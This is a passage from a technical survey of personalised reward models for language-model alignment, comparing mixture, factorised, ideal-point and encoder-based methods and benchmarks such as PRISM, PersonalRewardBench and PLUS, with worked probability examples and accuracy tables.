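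A single set of weights is also accurate only if people want the same things in every conversation. In PRISM, Chen and colleagues found that the weights on most features varied at least as much between conversations as between people. A single weight on brevity is therefore a compromise between conversations. A developer could learn separate weights for different kinds of prompts, but would then have fewer choices to estimate each set from. Reward models that read a person's reasons as text can in principle apply them differently to each prompt, but they don't give the user weights to see and change.

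## Reward models that learn individual differences without text

Most personalised reward models predict a person's next choice by comparing only a few of their earlier choices with other people's. Systems that read written reasons have to be compared with these models, because collecting text is worthwhile only if it adds information that the choices don't provide.

### Groups that share a taste

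A mixture reward model assumes that the population consists of a few groups and gives each group its own scores:

P(A preferred to B) = Σ η(k) · [σ(r_k(x, A) − r_k(x, B))]

Here η(k) is the share of people in group k, and r_k is that group's reward model. For a new person, these shares are the starting guess, and each choice updates them by Bayes' rule. In the 70/30 example, a new person has a 0.30 chance of belonging to the group that favours long answers. If the person then picks a long answer over a short one, the probability becomes:

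(0.30 × 0.9) / (0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

A second long choice raises it to 0.243 / 0.250 ≈ 0.97. Each long choice multiplies the odds by 9 and each short choice divides them by 9, so one of each returns the probability to 0.30. The predicted chance that the next choice is long rises from 34% to 74% after one long choice and to 88% after two. Real annotators seem to be less consistent, closer to picking their favourite kind 80% of the time. At that rate, each choice changes the odds by a factor of 4, and the probability that the person prefers long responses is 0.63 after one long choice and 0.87 after two.

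A written reason can be at least as informative as a second choice. Suppose the person picks the long answer and writes "This one said why each step matters". The remark further multiplies the odds that the person favours long answers. The multiplier is the ratio of how often people who favour long answers write such a remark after choosing a long answer to how often people who favour short answers do. If the ratio is 9, the probability rises from 0.79 to 0.97, as it would after another choice. If it is 30, the probability rises to 0.99. Invented reasons bring the ratio closer to 1, because people in either group can make them up.

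The calculation also overstates how much choices reveal, because it assumes that people disagree only about length. When responses differ in several ways at once, as in the earlier example with brevity and warmth, a remark can show which difference mattered.

In practice, the developer doesn't know the groups in advance and has to find them along with their scores. The usual method is expectation-maximization. It starts with rough reward models for the groups and repeats two steps:

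1. Calculate the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, as in the example.
2. Retrain each group's reward model on everyone's choices, weighting each annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to the group.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) is an early version for language models. It assigns each annotator entirely to the group whose reward model best explains that person's choices, regardless of group size, instead of using probabilities. In the 70/30 population, it would treat someone who had made only one choice, for the long answer, as certain to belong to the long-answer group, which would be wrong 21% of the time. This shortcut makes little difference when each person has made many choices. In a test where GPT-4 played 60 annotators, half from each of two groups, the method had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds.

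Chakraborty and colleagues also measured how well a reward model predicts a minority's choices when it does not separate annotators into such groups. With equal numbers of annotators from each group, a model trained on their pooled choices correctly predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When the first group outnumbered the second by ten to one, the figures were 72% and 42%. To address this, they train a single assistant, rather than personalised ones, to raise the reward of whichever group currently has the lowest. This assumes that scores are comparable between groups, and choosing consensus statements by the lowest score relies on a similar assumption.

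A mixture model assigns everyone in a group the same preferences, so it needs many groups when people differ in several unrelated ways. If people have independent two-way preferences about length, tone and formatting, the model needs eight groups, although three numbers per person would describe the same population.

### Personal weights on shared scores

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use such numbers as weights on a few reward functions that all users share:

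r_i(x, y) = Σ w_i(k) · R_k(x, y)

The formula is the same as for weights on named features, but the model learns unnamed functions R_k from everyone's choices. The idea comes from recommender systems, which fill in a large table of users' film ratings by assuming that a few underlying tastes explain most of them. LoRe learns the functions and the known users' weights together. For a new person, it fits only the weights, which takes a few labelled pairs.

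*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in a system called PReF but allows any weights, whereas LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. In the 70/30 example, PReF needs only one shared function, which scores the short answer 2.2 higher. The seventy have a weight of 1 on this function, and the thirty have a weight of −1. LoRe needs a second function that scores the long answer 2.2 higher, because nobody can have a negative weight on the first. LoRe's restriction has the advantage of keeping one user's scores from becoming vastly larger than another's, because each person's score gap is a weighted average of the shared gaps.

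The weights are hard to explain to users because different sets of functions and weights can give the same predictions. For example, a developer can double a shared function and halve everybody's weight on it without changing any prediction. More generally, Shenfeld and colleagues note that PReF's functions would fit the choices equally well after being mixed by any invertible matrix, as long as the weights changed to match. They had GPT-4 name the functions afterwards from the responses that scored highest and lowest, with labels such as "Informal vs. Formal". The labels resembled the traits of the simulated users in the training data, but another training run could have divided the same preferences into different functions.

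Neither system can represent a preference that the shared functions leave out. If nobody in the training data cared whether an answer cites its sources, there may be no function that rewards citations. Fitting weights for a new person who wants citations can't create that function, even though the person could state the preference in a sentence.

### Ideal points

Weighted sums also have trouble with people who want a moderate amount of something. If a shared function measures length, a positive weight always favours the longer answer and a negative weight the shorter one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, instead give each person an ideal point and score a response by how close it comes:

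r_i(x, y) = −‖f(x, y) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = Σ w_i(k) · p_k

The function f is shared by everyone and places similar responses near each other. The ideal point a_i is a weighted average of a few prototype points p_k, again with weights that can't be negative and add up to 1. (PAL leaves out the minus sign, so its "reward" is a distance and lower is better.) Suppose f measured only length, at 1, 2 and 3 units for a short, medium and long answer. A person whose ideal is 2 would give them −1, 0 and −1, so the medium answer scores highest. LoRe or PReF can rank the medium answer highest only if some of their shared functions don't rise or fall evenly with length. For example, if one function scores the three answers 0, 2 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 0, equal weights give 1.5, 2 and 1.5.

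Because each person's ideal point is an average of the prototypes, it can't be more extreme than they are. If the prototypes correspond to answers of 50 and 300 words, the ideal point of someone who wants 20 words can get no lower than about 50. A second version of PAL lets the ideal point depend on the prompt and measures how well the response's direction in the space matches it. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of LoRe's formula.

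PAL needs about 10 to 20 labelled pairs from a new person, and before that it can use the average of the known users' weights. Its best-known test closely resembles the 70/30 example but uses real text. The data are pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with artificial labels in which a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter one. With two prototypes and ten choices from each new user, PAL identified the preferred summary 91.6% of the time, compared with 55% for a model without personalisation. This shows that a few choices are enough to tell two sharply different groups apart, but it is little evidence of how well PAL works for people with mixed tastes.

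### Results for new users

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, PAL, and VPL (the vector-based model by Poddar and colleagues). The table shows accuracy for people who were not in the training data.

| Data | Choices per new person | Pooled | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, simulated users | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 pairs per known worker | 50 | 60.0% | 62.1% | 64.9% | 66.2% |
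| Reddit summaries, 150 pairs per known worker | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

The PersonalLLM result is the least informative because its simulated users score responses by a weighted average of ten existing reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. The Reddit labels come from real workers. LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each of the 20 known workers supplied 50 more pairs, mostly because the pooled model improved. Part of the lead therefore seems to come from using scarce training data better, not from differences between people.

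The same could be true of PRISM, where all known users together supplied only about 2,500 pairs. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* found that personal weights estimated from PRISM ratings added nothing to a pooled linear model, which is hard to reconcile with a 10-point lead from about four choices per person. A swap test on the weights would help settle this.

PReF has the stricter requirement that several people judge the same pairs in its training data. PRISM participants almost never did, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a language model to add artificial judgments until each prompt had 50. They describe real data with overlapping judgments as an important goal, and Community Alignment now has thousands of suitable prompts.

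PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new person. After each answer, it estimates where the person's weights are least certain and generates two responses that differ in that direction. With this method, 15 answers were as useful as more than 40 answers to random questions. Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the system on 28 volunteers. Each made 15 choices to set the weights and 15 more between a personalised response and GPT-4o's usual one. The volunteers preferred the personalised response 67% of the time (95% interval: 57% to 77%). But if most of them shared a taste that GPT-4o's default style didn't suit, they would also have preferred responses with a single adjustment for everybody. Offering each volunteer a response personalised for another volunteer would have tested this.

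### An encoder for choices

LoRe, PReF and PAL solve a small fitting problem for every new person. Poddar and colleagues avoid this in Variational Preference Learning (VPL) by training an encoder to turn labelled pairs directly into a user vector. A frozen language model first converts each response into an embedding. One network combines the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and an attention layer combines all of the person's pairs. The output is a mean and a variance for every number in the vector z, so the encoder describes a range of plausible vectors instead of just one. Training maximises:

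E[log σ(r(x, A, z) − r(x, B, z))] − β · KL(q(z | choices) ‖ p(z))

A is again the preferred response. The prediction term is high when vectors drawn from the encoder's distribution q help the reward model predict the person's choices. The KL divergence measures how far q is from a standard normal distribution p, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps everyone's vectors in the same region, so a new person's vector is likely to resemble some that the reward model was trained on.

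A new person answers two to eight questions. The encoder also outputs an uncertainty estimate, so the developer can pick the questions whose answers would reduce the uncertainty most. In simulated robot tasks, choosing questions this way halved the number needed for the same performance.

VPL also adjusts for scores whose scale differs between users. It replaces a response's score with the average probability that the user would prefer it to other responses, which is a Borda count for one person. This average lies between 0 and 1 for everybody, so users can be compared, but it depends on which other responses the developer includes.

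Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on UltraFeedback-P2, which has two types of simulated user. With a GPT-2 reward model, VPL scored 75%, while a pooled model scored 50%. Later tests, including Nam and colleagues' comparison, found almost no gain. The original test may have been easier because all the example choices came from a fixed set of 100 questions, or 16 for a larger model, so the encoder could learn what the answers to those questions reveal about a user. A developer could copy this by giving every new user the same short questionnaire.

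### When the model ignores the vector

In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) attribute VPL's failures to posterior collapse, a known problem with this kind of encoder. The encoder produces the same distribution for every user, so the reward model relies on tastes that everyone shares. To detect collapse, they count active units, the numbers in the vector whose means vary noticeably between users. Their method, SPL, is meant to prevent collapse.

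| Reward model and simulated users | Pooled | VPL | VPL's active units | SPL | SPL's active units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, two types | 62.3% | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| 3B, four types | 57.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 61.6% | 82% |
| 8B, two types | 62.6% | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| 8B, four types | 57.4% | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |

VPL collapsed completely when there were four types of user. With two types, about 90% of its units were active, but it was only 0.1 points better than the pooled model. A vector can evidently vary between users without helping to predict their choices, so developers should check accuracy as well as active units.

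VPL also collapsed with β at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the smallest value Kim and Kim tried, so an excessive penalty can't fully explain the collapse. With that β, a divergence of 100 nats would add only 0.00003 nats to the loss, a negligible penalty for better predictions. Kim and Kim suggest instead that preferences in long, varied texts are hard to compress into a vector, while the reward model can already predict many choices from the prompt and responses alone. Reward models that read text about annotators can learn to ignore it for that second reason.

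SPL creates an opposite for each user by reversing all of that user's labels. It then trains the encoder to give the two users vectors with opposite means and equal variances. Kim and Kim had seen this pattern arise without such training in a VPL run that did not collapse, and an encoder that ignores the labels can't produce it. The opposites are unrealistic, however, because someone who reverses every choice also prefers answers with mistakes. The method therefore treats tastes that everybody shares as if they were personal.

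Even without collapse, VPL seems to make poor use of additional choices. In Shenfeld and colleagues' comparison on simulated users, responses chosen with VPL beat unpersonalised ones 80% of the time after both 10 and 20 answers, while PReF's win rate rose from 83% to 85%. Bose and colleagues also saw little improvement and found that the vectors barely changed with more examples.

### Uncertain weights

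Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, combine VPL's encoder with LoRe's weighted sum. They object that LoRe and PReF settle on a single set of weights for each person, however little evidence there is. In their system, VRF, the encoder turns each choice into a normal distribution and merges these into one distribution q for the person. Each shared reward function has a distribution p_k of its own, and the person's weight on a function depends on how close the two are:

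w(k) ∝ exp(−W²(q, p_k) / T)

W² is the squared Wasserstein distance, which here is the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the spreads. The constant T sets how sharply the weights favour the nearest function. A new person supplies a few labelled pairs, and no fitting is needed.

VRF also makes a prediction more cautious when the functions disagree about a pair:

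P(A preferred to B) = σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Here m is the weighted average of the functions' score gaps and v is their weighted variance. If a person has a weight of 0.8 on a function that favours short answers by 2.2 and 0.2 on one that favours long answers by 2.2, LoRe gives the short answer a probability of σ(1.32), or 79%, and VRF's correction lowers this to 71%. A mixture model that considered the person 80% likely to belong to the short-answer group would predict 74%. The correction never changes which response has the higher predicted probability, so it can improve pairwise accuracy only through its effect on training.

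Lee and colleagues report that VRF is more accurate than VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF on PersonalLLM, Reddit summaries and PRISM. They want its measure of uncertainty to be higher for people whose choices point in different directions, but it can be the same for someone whose choices conflict as for someone whose choices are consistent. This is because the encoder processes each choice separately, and the formula for merging the resulting distributions narrows the result with every additional choice, even if the choices conflict. For example, if the distributions for two choices have means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1 each, the combined distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. The variance would also be 0.5 if both means were 1.

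Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that PAL, VPL, PReF and LoRe require labelled comparisons from every user. Without any comparisons from a user, these models can only predict what an average user would prefer, while a model that reads text can personalize its prediction using a single sentence.

### Disagreement without individuals

Distributional preference learning, by Siththaranjan and colleagues, needs nothing from a new person because it doesn't model individuals at all. It gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version, the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the prediction is:

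P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the 70/30 example, the model can give both answers a wide spread and place the short answer's mean 0.41 combined standard deviations above the long one's. It then predicts a 66% chance of preferring the short answer for everyone in both groups. The formula also treats the two scores as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like the short answer also dislike the long one.

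The spread is still useful for finding responses that divide people. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They calculated the share of the variation in scores that comes from the responses rather than from hidden differences in how people judged them. It was 89% for the helpfulness labels, 77% for the harmlessness labels and 53% for both together, so the model detected the conflict without any information about which annotators had judged which quality.

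They then scored each response by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises responses that some annotators would strongly reject. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, this cut the share of cases in which a model preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A developer could also use the spread of each distribution to decide which responses to ask people about, since written reasons are most useful where people disagree.

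### What pairwise labels can't identify

A wide spread of opinion doesn't have to come from lasting differences between people. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove how little anonymous choices reveal about its source. They describe each pair of responses by three quantities:

- μ, the average preference, is the share of choices for A minus the share for B.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance between people in their own average choice, counting A as 1 and B as −1.
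- α is the share of answers that would be "no preference" or a refusal to choose if the form allowed it.

Their theorem concerns data in which people must pick A or B and nobody records who picked what. Such data determine μ exactly, but τ and α can take any values that satisfy α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ², and collecting more data of this kind doesn't narrow them further.

In the 70/30 example, 66% of choices go to the short answer, so μ is 0.32. At least three other populations would produce exactly the same labels:

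| Population | Same person changes their answer when asked again | Would choose "no preference" | Best possible accuracy, knowing each person's taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 favour short and 30 favour long, each 90% of the time | 18% | 0% | 90% |
| Everyone picks short 66% of the time | 45% | 0% | 66% |
| 66 always pick short, 34 always pick long | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 32 always pick short, 68 don't care and guess | 34% | 68% | 66% |

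A pooled model scores 66% in every case. Information about the person could add 34 points in the third population and nothing in the second or fourth. People in the fourth do have lasting differences, but the short answer is at least as good a guess for everybody, so personalisation could improve only the predicted probabilities.

Two kinds of additional data resolve the ambiguity. Asking the same people about the same pair again reveals τ, and adding a "no preference" option reveals α. τ is twice the difference between how often two people disagree and how often one person gives a different answer the second time. In the 70/30 population, these rates are 45% and 18%, so τ is about 0.54. Saravanan and colleagues prove that neither addition determines the other quantity, so a developer who wants to know τ and α needs both kinds of data. Neither kind has to cover the whole dataset, and Saravanan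 and colleagues suggest collecting repeats on a smaller subset.

The proof depends on conditions that real annotators may not meet. It assumes that people who don't care choose either response with equal probability, whereas real annotators may favour the one on the left. It also assumes that repeated answers are independent, but people who remember their first answer may repeat it and appear more consistent than they are. The three-day gap in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reduces this problem, but measuring lasting disagreement also requires knowing how often different people disagreed about the same pairs. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on artificial data built to match the theorems.

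Recording who made each choice doesn't replace asking the same person the same question more than once. VPL, PAL, LoRe and PReF avoid repeats by assuming that a person's taste carries over from one prompt to another, so that two choices on different subjects work like one choice repeated. If someone wants short recipes but long medical answers, a model may treat the difference as inconsistency unless enough other people show the same pattern. A written reason could distinguish a real difference in taste from inconsistency. It could also explain a "no preference", which might mean that both answers were fine, that both were useless, or that the annotator didn't know enough to judge.

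These models also can't learn how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if people differ in ways the model doesn't observe, no method can always rank responses by their average value to people from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their college-admissions example, the labels would be the same whether the grant information was slightly useful to low-income students or decided whether they could attend. A student could write that it was decisive, but that remark wouldn't help a reward model trained only to predict choices if it could already predict the student's. Developers who want to account for such differences would have to use the text for more than prediction.

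## Testing whether text improves prediction for real people

To measure what text adds, a developer has to train several models on the same pairs and change only the information each one receives about the person. Researchers often instead compare a new personalised reward model with a weak pooled model, or with models trained on less data.

### A test protocol

The test needs five models. The table lists what each one receives and what a developer learns by comparing it with the model that reads a profile.

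| Model | Information about the person | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | None | Value of knowing anything about the person |
| Personal, without text | Vector or weights learned from earlier choices | What text adds to the choices |
| Raw history | Earlier choices and any comments, in full | Effect of shortening the history |
| Profile | Profile written from the same history | – |
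| Swapped profile | Another person's profile | Whether predictions depend on whose profile it is |

The pooled model should start from the same language model as the others, train on the same pairs and get as much tuning. If the profile model writes out its reasoning before it scores a response, the pooled model should too. The swapped profile should come from someone who discussed similar subjects. Swapping profiles shows only whether the model uses the profile, because the wrong profile can lower accuracy by more than the right one raises it.

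Developers should report accuracy for held-out conversations and held-out people separately, because a model can learn to recognise known people from their profiles.

Researchers should also calculate confidence intervals by resampling people, keeping all of a person's pairs together. Suppose each person contributes eight test pairs, one model is right and the other wrong on 20% of pairs, and the difference in the two models' accuracy has a correlation of 0.1 between pairs from the same person. Resampling single pairs would then make the interval too narrow by a factor of 1.3. Under the same assumptions, an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points requires about 370 people, and a gain of 1 point requires about 3,300. Most reported gains on PRISM are between 1 and 3 points.

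### PersonalRewardBench

Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench to test SynthesizeMe and other personalised reward models on real users of Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They wanted pairs on which reasonable people could disagree, so they applied three filters:

1. They kept only people with at least five preference pairs.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed prompts and responses that left no room for taste, such as a request to sort seven numbers. Its decisions matched the researchers' own labels 83% of the time.
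3. Five language models judged each remaining pair in both orders. The researchers removed the pairs on which all five agreed, because these were either too obvious or had a careless or hostile label.

| Stage | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 33,000 pairs (13,383 people) | 68,371 rated responses (1,396 people) |
| At least five pairs per person | 10,092 pairs (1,004) | 52,580 pairs (1,294) |
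| Room for taste | 3,927 pairs (353) | 26,663 pairs (734) |
| No consensus among the five models | 1,338 pairs (131) | 16,705 pairs (720) |

The last filter makes the benchmark hard because it removes many of the pairs that could be predicted from widely shared tastes. Accuracy on the benchmark therefore doesn't estimate accuracy in everyday use. OpenAI's o3 scored 56.3% on the PRISM part without any information about the person, but 62.4% on a different sample of PRISM.

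Half of the people are used for testing, 89 from Chatbot Arena and 378 from PRISM. The models can use the first 70% of each person's conversations and must predict the person's choices in the rest. *P-GenRM* repeats most of these tests and adds its own system. The table shows accuracy for models based on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues | PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | Chatbot Arena, *P-GenRM* | PRISM, *P-GenRM* |
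|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge, no personal information | 53.7% | 52.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Prompted judge with SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| VPL (vector from choices) | 54.9% | 58.2% | 58.1% | 58.3% |
| PAL (ideal point from choices) | 56.7% | 54.2% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| Pooled reward model with personas | 67.3% | 63.1% | – | – |
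| Pooled reward model with personas and examples | 69.7% | 62.7% | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM | – | – | 72.7% | 65.3% |

In Ryan and colleagues' results, the pooled model beats VPL and PAL by at least 6 points on PRISM, but it had far more training data. It trained on 43,532 PRISM pairs and 23,025 Chatbot Arena pairs, including unfiltered pairs and the test users' own earlier choices. VPL and PAL need several earlier choices from each person, so they trained on the benchmark's training users, 280 from PRISM and 23 from Chatbot Arena, or about 6,500 and 230 pairs at the average number per person. The comparison shows that a lot of pooled data is better than a little personal data, but not how VPL and PAL would do with equal data.

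The pooled models with and without personas trained on the same pairs, so the comparison is fair. On PRISM, adding personas changed accuracy by −0.1 points for the model with 3 billion parameters, −1.2 for the one with 8 billion and +0.5 for the one with 70 billion. The 95% interval on each accuracy is about ±1.7 points, so none of these differences is clearly real. On Chatbot Arena, adding both personas and examples raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 1.4 points. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 284 pairs, which would make this a gain of four pairs.

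Many training pairs had no persona, which limited how much personas could help. Only 59% of the PRISM training pairs and 18% of the Chatbot Arena pairs came with a SynthesizeMe prompt, because the other users had too little data to generate one. A reward model trained mostly on pairs without personas gets little training in how to use them.

SynthesizeMe helped prompted judges more, though the best judge still did worse than the pooled reward model. Most of the improvement came from examples of past choices. With Llama 3.3 70B, examples alone raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 62.0%, while a persona alone lowered it to 53.7%. Each additional past choice raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by about 0.8 points. Ryan and colleagues didn't find this trend on PRISM, perhaps because extra pairs from a PRISM participant often come from the same conversation.

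### P-GenRM's gain on PRISM

P-GenRM, which writes a description of the user and a list of criteria before it scores, is the only system in the table that beats the pooled model on both datasets. On PRISM, it leads by 2.1 points with the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.8 with the 70-billion-parameter one. Averaging 16 scores from the person's own history with scores from eight similar users raises the smaller model's accuracy from 65.3% to 68.1%. As on Chatbot Arena, some of P-GenRM's lead may come from reasoning at length, which the pooled model can't do.

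One experiment resembles a swap test. When P-GenRM received only the histories of eight similar users, its accuracy on PRISM fell 7.7 points to 57.7%, well below the pooled model. The system therefore does use the person's own history. But the drop is almost four times the gain over the pooled model, so using it to measure the benefit of personalisation would greatly exaggerate that benefit.

*P-GenRM* also reports accuracy separately for 50 groups of users with similar inferred preferences. Accuracy ranges from 58.1% to 75.1%, and the average over groups, 65.2%, is almost the same as the average over pairs, so the system's accuracy evidently doesn't depend on a few large groups. However, the groups are based on the model's own descriptions of people, so someone whose unusual taste the model missed may be grouped with people whose tastes are ordinary. Sorting people by how often the pooled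 model is wrong about them would better test whether personalisation helps the people it is meant to help.

### PLUS for known and new people

Nam and colleagues tested PLUS, which trains a profile writer and a reward model together. They trained the models on data from 1,000 PRISM participants who had completed the survey and all six conversations. They then tested how well the models predicted these participants' choices in a conversation absent from training, and the choices of 308 new people. Each profile was based on three earlier choices, and all the reward models had 0.5 billion parameters.

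| Model | Information about the person | Known people | New people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | None | 59.8% | 62.9% |
| Distributional preference learning | None | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| VPL | Vector from choices | 60.4% | 59.1% |
| Raw history | Past choices in full | 60.1% | 60.6% |
| Untrained profiles | Inferred by a language model | 61.3% | 62.3% |
| PLUS | Inferred by a trained profile writer | 62.9% | 59.7% |
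| Survey priorities | Participants' own slider answers | 62.6% | 62.3% |

PLUS did best for known people, 3.1 points above the pooled model, but was 3.2 points below it for new people. Nam and colleagues don't give intervals for these figures. The PRISM test set has only about 1,000 pairs, so the 95% interval for the difference between two models is nearly 3 points on either side, even before allowing for several pairs from the same person.

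Distributional preference learning gives another reason for caution. Like the pooled model, it has no information about the person. The only difference is that it predicts a distribution of scores instead of a single score. This alone raised accuracy by 2.0 points for known people and 2.4 for new ones. PLUS is 1.1 points more accurate than this stronger baseline for known people, but 5.6 points less accurate for new ones.

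Nam and colleagues explain that the unpersonalised models do well on new people by predicting what the majority prefers, and that PRISM is small for the variety of tastes it contains. But PLUS could also have predicted the majority's choice by ignoring the profiles. It scored below the pooled model, which suggests it learned something from the known people's profiles that was misleading for others. With about 20 training pairs per person, the reward model may have linked particular phrases to individuals. Profiles from the untrained writer did 2.6 points better on new people, which fits this explanation, but the difference could also be chance.

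Predictions using participants' survey priorities were almost equally accurate for new people and for people whose other choices were in the training data. But for new people they were no more accurate than the pooled model's predictions, so the survey helped, at best, only with people in the training data.

### PLUS's 72% win rate

Nam and colleagues also gave PLUS profiles to GPT-4o and had it answer prompts from the 308 new people. The personalised response beat GPT-4o's default response 72% of the time. With GPT-4.1, the win rate was 69%.

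The reward model trained on survey priorities, rather than people, chose between these responses, and it had identified only 62.3% of new people's preferred responses. If it makes mistakes equally often on the generated responses, and those mistakes are unrelated to which response is personalised, personalised responses could win at most 62.3% of the time, even if people preferred every one. The 72% win rate therefore means that either the model is more accurate on these pairs or it systematically gives higher scores to something that the profiles add.

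The second explanation is plausible because many PLUS profiles describe a preference for detail and balance that most participants may share. In one example, GPT-4o was asked whether Jesus is the Son of God. Its default answer gave the Christian view, and the personalised answer added Jewish and Islamic views. Testing responses based on another person's profile would show how much of the win rate depends on using the participant's own profile.

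### Why a raw profile can lower accuracy

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, studied what happens when a reward model receives a person's history without preparation. Their benchmark, which is unrelated to the similarly named PersonalRewardBench, has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different person. Each question comes with a rubric listing what that person wants the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that follows the rubric and another that avoids it.

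The labels therefore record which response follows the rubric, and nobody chose between the two. Human annotators rated the responses on a scale from 1 to 5. Responses written to follow the rubric scored about 4.9 for meeting it, and the others about 1.5. Both kinds scored above 4.2 for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

Without any information about the person, Gemini 3 Flash picked the right response in 72% to 76% of cases, depending on the subject. Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between personal rubrics and general helpfulness. For example, one rubric calls for advice on communicating with a supervisor, which many people asking the same question would want. Style also helps identify some of the right responses, since a classifier given only the frequencies of common words such as "the" and "of" was right 61% to 65% of the time. When given the true rubric, Gemini was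 right 98% to 99% of the time.

In the main test of personal information, the profile consisted of the ten past questions most relevant to the new one and what the person had written about each. On average, adding this profile to existing reward models made them less accurate. Ma and colleagues give two reasons. First, the models were trained only on prompts and responses, so an input that includes a person's history is unlike their training data. Second, the history concerns other questions, so the model has to infer what it implies for this one. A model that hasn't been trained to do this may even treat the old questions as part of the request and penalise a response for not answering them.

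To solve both problems, Ma and colleagues trained another model, called the planner, to write a rubric from the question and the history. The reward model then receives the rubric instead of the history. A rubric is closer to an ordinary instruction than a history is, and it states what the history implies for this question. With the planner's rubrics, accuracy recovered and was often higher than with no personal information.

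This doesn't show that the rubrics are personal. Some of what a person wants from an answer is predictable from the question, so a planner given only the question might write rubrics that work almost as well. The comparison doesn't include that planner or one given another person's history.

The researchers also trained reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs, with and without a text profile of each user, and tested them on the new benchmark. The profile raised accuracy in 12 of 15 comparisons with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but lowered it in 10 of 15 with the 3-billion-parameter model. The larger model's gains may partly reflect its low accuracy without the profile. On lifestyle questions, its pooled version rose from 57.5% to 60.3% with the profile, while the smaller model's pooled version scored 71.2% without one. Some of the versions without a profile also received other context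 about the user, which makes these differences harder to interpret.

### Profiles and retrieved history

A developer can also select a few relevant items from a person's history for each new request. *Bounded Personas Match Retrieval on Classification but Not Regression* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with using a written profile on two tasks. One was to predict which of 15 categories a person would assign to a news article, and the other was to predict the person's 1-to-5 rating of a product. Each test had 200 people, who typically had about 188 past items.

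All methods used the same 7-billion-parameter language model without further training. Each profile is about 250 tokens long and contains a summary of the person's preferences, a few past examples, and rules such as giving a 3 to products that are defective but usable. The table's rating error is the average distance from the true rating, so lower is better.

| Information about the person | Accuracy, news categories | Error, product ratings |
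|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5% | 0.500 |
| Random other person's profile | 66.5% | 0.565 |
| Own profile, one round of writing | 75.5% | 0.425 |
| Own profile, revised once | 74.5% | 0.455 |
| 5 most relevant past items | 76.5% | 0.285 |
| 20 most relevant past items | 79.0% | 0.250 |
| Full history | 71.5% | 0.280 |

A person's own profile improved accuracy on news by 10 to 11 points, while a random person's profile improved it by only 2, so most of the gain depended on the profile being the right person's. But the random profile probably changed the subject matter too, so the personal part of the gain may be smaller than this difference suggests, as in Romanova and colleagues' experiments with news readers.

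On news, the difference between using a profile and using five retrieved items was not statistically significant, but a test with 200 people could have missed a real difference of several points. On ratings, retrieval was clearly better. Yoon and colleagues suggest that a short description can convey a rule for sorting articles but not how strictly someone uses a five-point scale. If they are right, profiles should be at less of a disadvantage in predicting which of two responses a person prefers, since that depends only on which one the person would score higher. But a rule about news categories is much simpler than most tastes in AI responses, and none of these tests used preference pairs.

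Using the full history gave worse predictions than using five relevant items on news, but better ones on ratings. The news result is further evidence that irrelevant items in a long history can worsen a model's predictions. Developers of reward models should therefore test retrieved history as well as the full history.

### From accuracy to better responses

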